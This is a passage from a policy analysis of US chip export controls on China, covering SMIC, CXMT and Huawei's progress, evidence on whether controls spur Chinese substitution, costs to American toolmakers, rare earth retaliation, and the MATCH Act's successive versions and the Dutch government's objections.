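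Stacking is a real gain, but the leading chip companies can do it too. Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in every layer and dividing by the area of one layer. STEEL Team and colleagues applied the same method to an AMD processor planned for 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

SMIC is also far smaller than TSMC. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. TSMC's was $46.7 billion, and its 2 nm chips alone probably brought in about as much as all of SMIC's sales.

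### High-bandwidth memory

By late 2026 a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was limiting how many AI chips China could make. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some without naming the maker.

CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a type of advanced AI memory, by the end of the year. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people, puts the share of CXMT's chips that work (the yield) at 20 to 30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to make four chips for each usable one, while SK Hynix has to make about 1.4.

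One of the two sources said CXMT's samples performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung was already selling HBM4, which puts CXMT one generation behind by product name and about two by performance.

CXMT is going ahead anyway because its customers are desperate. Smuggled HBM can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50%.

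China made no HBM in 2022, so even this is progress. CXMT has done much better in ordinary DRAM, where it ranked fourth in the second quarter of 2026 with 10% of world revenue. STEEL Team and colleagues found CXMT memory and Samsung memory in different units of the same Huawei phone model. CXMT's process was about one generation older than Samsung's. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that CXMT announced mass production on a newer process in September 2026.

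### AI chips

Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and the ratio could reach 17 by 2027, according to Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith, who had opposed the H20 sales, took these figures from the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, so they probably aren't an independent check on McGuire's estimates.

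For total output, Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank that also favours controls. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, it estimates 2026 production at 6.89 million for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or 1 to 2% of the American total. Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely before, but even three times the upper estimate would be only 7% of the American total.

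Huawei has brought forward its next major AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. An earlier launch could narrow the performance gap, but it wouldn't give Huawei more HBM or wafers, so it may do little for output.

China is much closer to the US in AI models than in chips, partly because Chinese companies don't depend only on Chinese chips. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and, he says, train their models on the answers of American ones. The quality of Chinese AI models is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese fabs can make.

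### Chinese toolmakers

In 2015 the Chinese government published targets for replacing foreign equipment. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020, make immersion scanners by 2025, and make EUV machines by 2030. Gregory Allen's November 2024 CSIS report, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, finds that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide. Bernstein put the Chinese share at 15%. By either estimate, they were far behind the plan, and almost everything they sold was for mature chips.

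Those shares are three years old, and Chinese toolmakers have probably gained since. Hua Hong's work on 7 nm with SiCarrier is one sign that they are reaching more advanced fabs.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though a country that copies a proven design could be quicker.

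### Where the measures disagree

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic node | 7 nm against 3 nm (late 2022) | Improved 7 nm against 2 nm (2026) | Grew from two nodes to three |
| Phone chips | Huawei about four years behind Apple (2025) | About three years behind (2026) | Shrank |
| HBM | None made in China (2022) | Limited production planned, one or two generations behind (2026) | Shrank |
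| Best AI chip | American chips 5 times as powerful (late 2025) | 5 to 8 times (mid-2026) | Probably grew |
| Chinese toolmakers' home market | 9.6 to 15% (2023) | No comparable figure | Unclear |
| EUV machines | No known working prototype (2022) | A prototype that had made no working chips (late 2025) | Shrank, but China still can't make chips with EUV |

The first two rows differ partly because of chip design. Huawei can make a better phone chip on the same SMIC process by changing the design, and phone buyers care about the result. The measures are also affected by different controls. EUV machines, which China can't buy, matter most for the logic node. China did best in ordinary DRAM, where CXMT bought most of the tools it needed.

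### Would China have advanced faster with access?

The lead's growth doesn't prove that the controls caused it. In November 2024, William Reinsch of CSIS and his colleagues argued that the controls were speeding up China's replacement of American equipment, while Allen, also at CSIS, argued that China had been trying to replace it all along.

Allen's evidence about the Chinese government's intentions is strong. A state plan called for self-sufficiency in chips as early as 2006. The toolmaker AMEC received state investment in 2015, and its rival Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021, before the October 2022 rules. Chinese companies also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without American controls to spur them on.

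But fab managers chose the tools, not the government, and in 2017 they had little reason to risk a production line on an untried Chinese etching machine when Applied or Lam would sell them a proven one. American controls changed that. Allen accepts that the shock came in April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips, and that Chinese chipmakers then tried harder to buy Chinese tools. He replies that wanting Chinese tools isn't enough to produce good ones, and that the later controls also deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expertise.

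To test whether the 2022 rules set off a boom among Chinese toolmakers, CSIS collected the research spending of the eight largest listed ones. Their spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but growth slowed a little after 2021, which counts against a boom. Allen acknowledges that the slowdown could have other explanations, such as fabs putting off Chinese purchases while they stockpiled foreign machines. The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and SMEE, the main Chinese maker of lithography machines, where a boom would matter most.

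### What happened after the 2007 controls

An older rule provides better evidence on how controls affect innovation. In June 2007, in the same package that created the Validated End-User programme, BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if exporters knew the goods were for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the way BIS chose those goods as a natural experiment.

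BIS had originally proposed to control 77 categories of goods. After public comments it dropped 18 and kept 59. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18. Their estimate of the rule's effect is

effect = (change at firms that had imported controlled goods) − (change at firms that had imported only the dropped goods)

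The second group shows what would probably have happened without the rule. The full model also controls for permanent differences between firms, conditions in each county each year, and how fast each firm was growing and innovating beforehand. The data include customs records of individual shipments, firms' research spending, and the text of their patents.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
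| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in technologies related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of those goods | +361% |

The first two results show that the rule worked as a barrier, since other countries only partly replaced the American goods. The last result is the most relevant to chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies that already made the controlled goods, and sold them to the affected firms, more than quadrupled their patenting in those fields but didn't significantly increase it in others. Triolo would expect the same of a Chinese toolmaker whose customers can no longer buy from Applied Materials.

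The study has limits as a guide to r. BIS considered military uses, American companies' exports and whether China could get the items elsewhere when it chose the 18 categories to drop, so the two groups of firms may have differed in ways the model misses. Patents also measure effort better than ability. A toolmaker can file hundreds of patents on lithography without building a scanner that works, and a fourfold increase from a low base can still be a fairly small number of patents. The study doesn't measure whether the affected firms caught up with foreign rivals.

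Controls seem to make Chinese companies try much harder to replace foreign machines, which makes it hard to claim, as Feith does, that controls don't drive Chinese substitution. Whether the extra effort makes up for the lost machines depends on how difficult they are to replace.

### Evidence since 2024

Events since 2024 support Allen's view for the hardest technologies. Every company that makes 5 nm chips commercially uses EUV machines, and SMIC, which has none, is still making chips on an improved 7 nm process. If SMIC had received the EUV machine it was waiting for in 2019, it would very likely be more advanced today, however hard it is trying now.

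CXMT's work on HBM also gives him some support. The company began developing HBM3E in 2024, and Washington didn't restrict sales of HBM to China until December that year. CXMT may have seen the restriction coming, but the chance to sell into a fast-growing market was reason enough to start.

The way Chinese companies have worked together since then is stronger evidence that the controls spurred China's chip industry. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. A company wouldn't normally license its best process to its largest domestic rival. They warn that controls aimed at SMIC alone become less effective as the knowledge spreads. Huawei, Chinese universities and SMIC have also had to build their own chip design software.

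Both authors could be right about different tools. Access to foreign equipment would probably have brought China to 5 nm sooner, but the controls have probably helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, whose products were closer to matching foreign ones. Easing the controls now might not reverse that benefit. Allen thought no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment, and two years later industry observers in the Global Times were still calling the shift irreversible.

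### What the controls have cost American companies

Crosignani and colleagues (2024), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, studied American suppliers after their Chinese customers came under export controls. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, the suppliers' share prices, bank lending, profits and employment all fell. Crosignani and colleagues estimated the loss in market value at about $130 billion. That figure covers suppliers in many industries and reflects the losses investors expected, which may be larger or smaller than the companies' actual losses.

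The big toolmakers did well in the same period. CSIS found that sales to China by Applied, Lam and KLA grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese buyers ordered early to get ahead of future controls. If so, those orders replaced later ones, and the decline in the toolmakers' China sales in 2025 may be the first result.

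The fall in research that Reinsch feared in 2022 also hadn't happened two years later. According to their annual reports, the three companies together spent about $5.5 billion on research in fiscal 2022 and $6.4 billion in fiscal 2024. But China was buying record amounts during this time, so these figures don't show what a ban covering most of that market would do.

Allen argues more generally that toolmakers' lost sales in China will be replaced by sales elsewhere. If a Chinese fab can't buy an advanced tool, another chipmaker will need one to meet world demand for chips. ASML's finance chief told investors that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, wherever chipmakers produce them. The argument is strong for advanced chips but weaker for chips that only a Chinese fab would have made because the government was paying for the factory.

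The clearest loss was in American manufacturing. CSIS divided the three companies' equipment sales to China by American exports of such equipment to China:

| Year | Ratio of sales to exports | Approximate share supplied from outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 68% |

The shares are rough because the export figures include some sales by other companies. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around the controls, a route that BIS closed in December 2024. More recently, Chinese customers have asked toolmakers to remove American citizens from their supply chains. Allen concludes that half measures bring nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits. He may be overstating this, since half measures also allowed the toolmakers to make record sales.

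### Rare earths

China's retaliation has also disrupted US manufacturing. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export rare earths and magnets, which soon caused shortages. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it couldn't get enough magnets.

The October rules went further and resembled American ones. They would have required licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would have reviewed sales case by case if the buyer planned to use the material for logic chips at 14 nm or below. China suspended these rules in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

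The chip controls account for only some of this harm, since China probably introduced the April licences at least partly in response to Trump's tariffs. But the retaliation has weakened the controls themselves. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restrictions less than two months later in a deal over rare earths. It then suspended the affiliates rule, a decision Feith attributes to Beijing's threats. China can now hurt the United States within weeks of a new control, while the control's benefits may take years to appear.

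### How fast is China moving?

In the gap formula, r is China's pace relative to the leaders'. For logic chips, the gap grew from about four years in mid-2022 to between six and eight in late 2026, a period of about four and a half years. That gives

r = 1 − (growth in the gap ÷ years passed)

or between 1 − 4/4.5 ≈ 0.1 and 1 − 2/4.5 ≈ 0.6. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because SMIC's early 7 nm chips were cruder than TSMC's. If SMIC was really five years behind in 2022, r could be nearly 0.8.

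Bernstein's estimate for phone chips is very different. It has the gap falling from four years to three in a single year, which means Huawei made about two years of progress in that year (r was about 2). Huawei is unlikely to keep that up, because it can move from one layer to two only once, and adding a third would bring more heat and lower yields.

Over the next few years, SMIC's gap with TSMC may change less in nodes than in years. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC could match TSMC's 5 nm density without EUV, but that this would be harder than its last step, which took about two years. If it takes until 2028, SMIC would be eight years behind, and r since 2022 would be about 0.3. TSMC plans volume production of its next full node, A14, in the same year, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, so SMIC would still be three nodes behind (from 5 nm to 3, 2 and 1.4).

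When China could buy foreign machines a few years late, its pace was close to the leaders' for much of the time. Its pace of 0.1 to 0.8 since 2022 therefore suggests that denying it machines has slowed its progress in advanced logic, and the countrywide EUV ban is probably the main reason. Because of that ban, a Chinese EUV machine is the development most likely to push r back above 1.

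## What would the MATCH Act change?

The EUV ban works because the Dutch government applies it to every Chinese buyer. The MATCH Act would extend that approach to immersion scanners and other chokepoint tools. If allied governments did not adopt matching controls in time, the US government would impose its own on their companies.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would impose a countrywide ban on certain tools and separate restrictions on certain Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 as H.R. 8170, with ten cosponsors from both parties. His office named Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim as the senators behind the companion bill, S. 4281.

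### Tools and facilities

As originally written, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give BIS and the State Department 60 days to list the chokepoint tools. A machine or component qualifies if China does not make it "in high volume" with capabilities comparable to the world market leader's product. The same test applies to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Suppliers could not sell a listed tool to anyone in China except fabs that foreign companies already own there.

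Some tools would go on the list automatically. They include all immersion scanners, cobalt deposition tools, and cryogenic etchers, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures. They also include the tools that make vertical connections through a chip, which stacked memory needs.

The restrictions on companies would cover far more goods. They would apply to any item that is or could be under US jurisdiction, including any foreign product containing a chip designed or made with American technology. Nobody could send these items to a fab that makes advanced chips, or to any facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker.

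The original bill also covers any facility those companies have ever owned and any company that has a joint venture or technology-sharing agreement with them. Read literally, that could include the factories of a European chipmaker that had a joint venture with Hua Hong.

The MATCH Act would reverse BIS's 2023 decision to let Chinese toolmakers buy ordinary parts, and it would hold Dutch and Japanese suppliers to the same limits. Triolo argues that denying China foreign machines helps Chinese toolmakers. The act's supporters can answer that these toolmakers would gain customers but lose foreign parts.

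Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If a country missed the deadline, BIS would have to extend American rules to that country's companies, either by claiming jurisdiction over their machines or by restricting what they could do with American components. BIS could lift those rules once the country had adopted its own. The law would expire after five years.

### How the bill has changed

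In April, Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (US House of Representatives, 2026). In June, he offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), for the annual defence bill.

| | Introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 20 April | Defence bill amendment, 16 June |
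|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licensing policy for exports | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Denial | Licence required | Licence required |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Chinese toolmakers | All | All | All |
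| Tools listed automatically | Four named types, plus tools already under US countrywide licensing; three control-list entries unless officials exempt an item | Tools that already face a countrywide presumption of denial from the US or an ally; two control-list entries and part of a third | Two control-list entries and part of a third |
| China's tools must match | The market leader's, judged at enactment | The market leader's | Those of the United States and allied suppliers |

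Later versions of the bill identify SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to an earlier defence law. They no longer name immersion scanners, but they include a control-list entry for lithography machines and disregard one of its technical limits. This probably has the same effect as the original wording, which covered immersion scanners "regardless of overlay", or how precisely they align one layer with the next.

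Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that lawmakers had dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers but kept the limits on CXMT, YMTC and SMIC. The change may help toolmakers less than it seems, because YMTC, which makes NAND and is an obvious customer for these etchers, still couldn't buy them freely. Officials could also put the etchers back on the list if they found that China can't make them.

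Removing Hua Hong's name matters more, because it would let the company's ordinary fabs buy ordinary equipment. Its Fab 6 would still face the restrictions if officials found that it makes 7 nm chips. Removing Huawei's name would make it harder to act against fabs that secretly work for Huawei. The original bill covered any factory "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei. Under the later versions, officials would first have to show that the factory makes advanced chips.

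The new wording on SMIC, CXMT and YMTC is ambiguous. It covers any facility of a named company "that is restricted" by American controls on buyers or uses as of 1 January 2026. If "restricted" describes the company, the bill covers all of the company's facilities, including SMIC's 28 nm fabs. If it describes the facility, a SMIC fab that American rules don't restrict could keep buying ordinary equipment from Japan. The law could do little about SMIC's wafer bridge until this is settled.

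Another inconsistency disadvantages allies that don't adopt their own controls. Under the later versions, allied governments need only adopt a presumption of denial, but if a country misses the deadline, BIS must apply controls "prohibiting" shipments to the restricted facilities. By adopting its own rules, a government would therefore keep some room to approve sales that it might lose by refusing.

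The April version also added protection for American companies by specifying that nothing in the law directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies don't match in practice. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained to BIS about such mismatches.

### Where the bill stands

The committee further amended the substitute and approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to *MATCH Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) calls the session the largest on export controls in the history of Congress. The committee also approved bills to station more export control officers abroad and to let BIS hire more experts, which would help BIS enforce fab-level controls.

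The sponsors then turned to the defence bill, which often carries other legislation because Congress passes it every year. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Reserve Organization of America's *House Passes FY 2027 NDAA Carrying Reserve Component Priorities*. A week earlier, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that the MATCH Act would be in a package of changes to the Senate version. The item cited "multiple sources" and noted that the Trump administration had not taken a public position on the bill.

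The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026. With a vote approaching, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would appeal directly to Congress. Negotiators could still change the licensing policy wording that determines how much discretion officials would keep.

### One scanner, two buyers

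The change is easiest to see with ASML's NXT:1980i scanner.

| Sale or service | Before the bill | Bill as introduced | April and June versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i for a Chinese company that makes only car chips | Dutch officials decide case by case | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| NXT:1980i for SMIC | Dutch officials decide case by case | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Ordinary Japanese tool for a SMIC 28 nm fab | Usually allowed | Denied | Presumption of denial, if the fab counts as restricted |
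| Repair of a scanner at the car-chip company | Usually allowed | Denied | Licence required |
| NXT:1980i for a fab that a South Korean company already owns in China | Dutch officials decide case by case | Outside the bill's ban | Outside the bill's ban |

Under the original bill, officials would have to refuse a sale to the car-chip company just as they would a sale to SMIC, even if they were certain that the scanner would never leave the building. Under a presumption of denial, the company could at least argue its case, and an official could consider its record. But refusal would still be likely, and many sellers would probably not bother to apply.

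Under the MATCH Act, the owner's nationality would be the only factor that still affects how a fab in China is treated, and only for existing fabs. A new South Korean fab in China would face the countrywide ban. BIS could keep refusing upgrades for existing fabs under its own rules, so the bill would not settle SK Hynix's dispute over Dalian.

The original servicing ban would have been the most drastic change, because it covered machines that China already owns, which a sales ban leaves running. If McGuire is right that China would struggle to maintain its DUV machines without ASML's engineers, those machines would gradually stop working under a servicing ban. In the earlier example, 14 diverted scanners did 210 scanner-years of unwanted work over fifteen years. If they broke down after three years without service, that total would fall to 42 scanner-years.

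But the 56 scanners that stayed in mature fabs would break down too. Their owners would lose machines they had bought legally and used as promised, and buyers of ordinary chips would lose some of their supply. Congress had good reason to drop the automatic denial, because a licence requirement lets officials refuse service at an advanced fab and approve it at a car-chip fab, provided they can tell the two apart.

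### Is this a small yard?

The automatic list is fairly narrow. The June version contains two control-list entries and part of a third, and most of what they cover already needs an American licence. The main change is that allied companies would have to follow much the same rules.

The chokepoint test could make the list much longer, because a tool doesn't have to be advanced to meet it. ASML's dry lithography machines are older and less precise than its immersion scanners, which print through a layer of water. The dry machines also meet the definition if Chinese companies don't make comparable ones in high volume. Under the later versions of the bill, officials are to look for tools that "warrant export controls" for national security, which gives them a reason to leave dry machines out but doesn't require them to.

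The MATCH Act would also enlarge the yard at restricted facilities, where it would cover every item within Washington's reach, from any allied supplier. It would therefore combine a countrywide control on a few tools with a control on everything at a limited number of companies and fabs. The United States already combines the two in its own export controls, and the bill would make its allies do the same.

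### What happens when China can make the tool?

The chokepoint test would write into law what a bipartisan group of House members requested in February 2026. It resembles Gates's idea of reserving the strictest controls for technologies that no foreign company or government could duplicate.

A limit based on China's ability works quite differently from one based on distance from the frontier:

| | Leading chipmakers have moved on from the tool | Leading chipmakers still rely on it |
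|---|---|---|
| **China can't make it** | A relative lead allows the sale; the chokepoint test forbids it | Both forbid the sale |
| **China can make it** | Both allow the sale | A relative lead forbids the sale; the chokepoint test allows it |

The NXT:1980i is a borderline case. The leading fabs still need immersion scanners for many layers, but they can buy better models, so officials pursuing a relative lead might well release the 1980i. Under the chokepoint test, it stays restricted until a Chinese company can match it.

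This test suits the goal of a maximal lead. Withholding a tool slows China only while China has no good substitute, and under the test the control lasts until China has one.

The timing is bad for foreign sellers, though. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on an etching tool that only American and Japanese companies make well. In its first years it produces a few poor machines, and the ban continues. Then it sells hundreds that are good enough for 28 nm but worse than the foreign ones, and the ban still continues because volume isn't enough without comparable quality. Meanwhile, Chinese fabs have to buy the local machine, and their money and advice help to improve it. Officials lift the ban only when the Chinese machine is as good as the foreign ones.

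The American and Japanese companies can now sell in China again, but they face a Chinese rival that already has the customers and whose product is as good as theirs. They were shut out while their product was better. Under a relative-lead policy, they could have kept selling older models during that time and made it harder for the Chinese company to get established.

This objection, like the Semiconductor Industry Association's, is weaker for immersion scanners. A Chinese scanner company would need lenses and lasers as well as customers, and the bill is meant to deny it foreign parts. The April version requires officials to consider optics, lasers, deep ultraviolet light sources and several smaller parts as possible chokepoints. The policy depends on these parts being harder to copy than complete machines have been.

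Officials might rarely use the release rule. The original bill based the test on China's ability on the day the law took effect, so a tool that China learned to make a year later would have stayed on the list. The later versions removed that date and require a yearly review. But tools that those versions list automatically would stay listed regardless of what China can make, and the law would expire after five years. The rule would therefore release a tool only if officials had added it to the list and China caught up within those five years.

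Officials also have to find out what China can make. The Chinese government has reason to hide some of its progress, as it apparently did with the prototype EUV machine. A Chinese toolmaker that benefits from the ban has reason to look less capable than it is, and an American company that wants to resume sales may overstate what its Chinese rival can do. The later versions of the bill let companies give officials information in confidence, which will help only if officials consider how each company stands to gain from what it tells them.

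The June change to the benchmark could affect whether a Chinese tool passes. A Chinese scanner that matched an older Japanese model but not ASML's would clearly fail a comparison with the market leader, but it might pass a comparison with products "sold by the United States and allied supplier countries", since that wording doesn't specify which product counts.

### The sponsors' case

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to "for years to come". Baumgartner presented the bill as a way to close "back doors" and said America and its allies must move "in lockstep".

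Mast exaggerates, since China makes large numbers of chips and already owns hundreds of the machines. The claim is much stronger when limited to 7 nm chips, because China's output of them depends on immersion scanners it can't make. The existing limits on fabs and companies left allied toolmakers free to sell China a great deal of equipment, and the MATCH Act directly addresses that gap.

A statute would also be harder to trade away than the affiliates rule, which BIS suspended as part of the truce with Beijing. Tom's Hardware described the bill as an attempt to strip the Commerce Department of its discretion. That is one of the bill's main attractions for people who think the department has used its discretion badly.

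The sponsors acknowledge in the bill's text that China could stockpile tools during any extension of the deadline, but it could just as easily do so during the original period. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, China would buy about 37 in 150 days and 59 in 240. Congress gave its allies three more months to negotiate, which may also have given China time to buy another 22 scanners. The Dutch could prevent that by refusing licences in the meantime, but their government opposes the bill and has little reason to do so.

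### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government objects mainly to who makes the decision. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands would always decide its own export controls, adding, "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The next day, Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

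The Dutch had tried persuasion first. By June, ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026) reported that in September Prime Minister Jetten was confident of reaching a compromise with Trump. By 2 December he was in Paris with President Macron, calling the bill "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

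The bill would give allies time to impose the ban under their own laws, but if the Dutch did not, the United States would. BIS would also have to write to the heads of allied toolmakers to explain the American penalties. The Dutch government has already restricted EUV machines and several immersion scanners at Washington's request, so it could understandably find this insulting.

How much the insult matters depends on what Washington later needs from the Dutch. If American jurisdiction over ASML's machines is as hard to escape as McGuire thinks, the United States could enforce the ban without much Dutch goodwill. But it would still want Dutch help with customs checks, servicing, and controls on whatever tool becomes important next. The MATCH Act would reverse Sullivan's choice to negotiate with allies instead of coercing them.

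The European Union has taken the Dutch side. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns about the bill on 30 November, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The article comes from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in European opposition.

### What ASML could lose

The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. If that figure is annual, it equals nearly four-fifths of ASML's 2024 sales in China. Sjoerdsma said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

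His warning fits the original bill better than the later versions. If officials kept to the automatic list, ASML could keep selling dry machines to Chinese companies that the bill doesn't restrict and apply for licences to service immersion scanners. If they used the chokepoint test as broadly as its wording allows, he could be nearly right. ASML's suppliers would lose orders too, and those that sell parts directly to Chinese toolmakers would face the restrictions themselves.

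Allen argues that chipmakers elsewhere will buy the machines instead. That is somewhat reassuring for ASML, but less so for its sales to subsidised fabs that make ordinary chips.

### Beijing's response

The Chinese government denounced the American chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, and state media call the MATCH Act "long-arm jurisdiction". Beijing's own rare earth rules of October 2025 would also have applied to foreign-made goods, so it is not opposed to extraterritorial controls in principle. Its ability to retaliate is more serious, since ASML could face Chinese penalties for obeying American law and American penalties for disobeying it.

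The MATCH Act's limits on officials' discretion attract supporters, but they would also make retaliation harder to settle. When China restricted rare earths in 2025, Washington offered to suspend its own rules. Under the act, officials could delay the deadline once, by up to 60 days, and only if an ally was already moving to adopt the controls. After that, they would need Congress to change the law. This might persuade Beijing that threats are pointless, or it might prolong magnet shortages for American carmakers while Congress debates.
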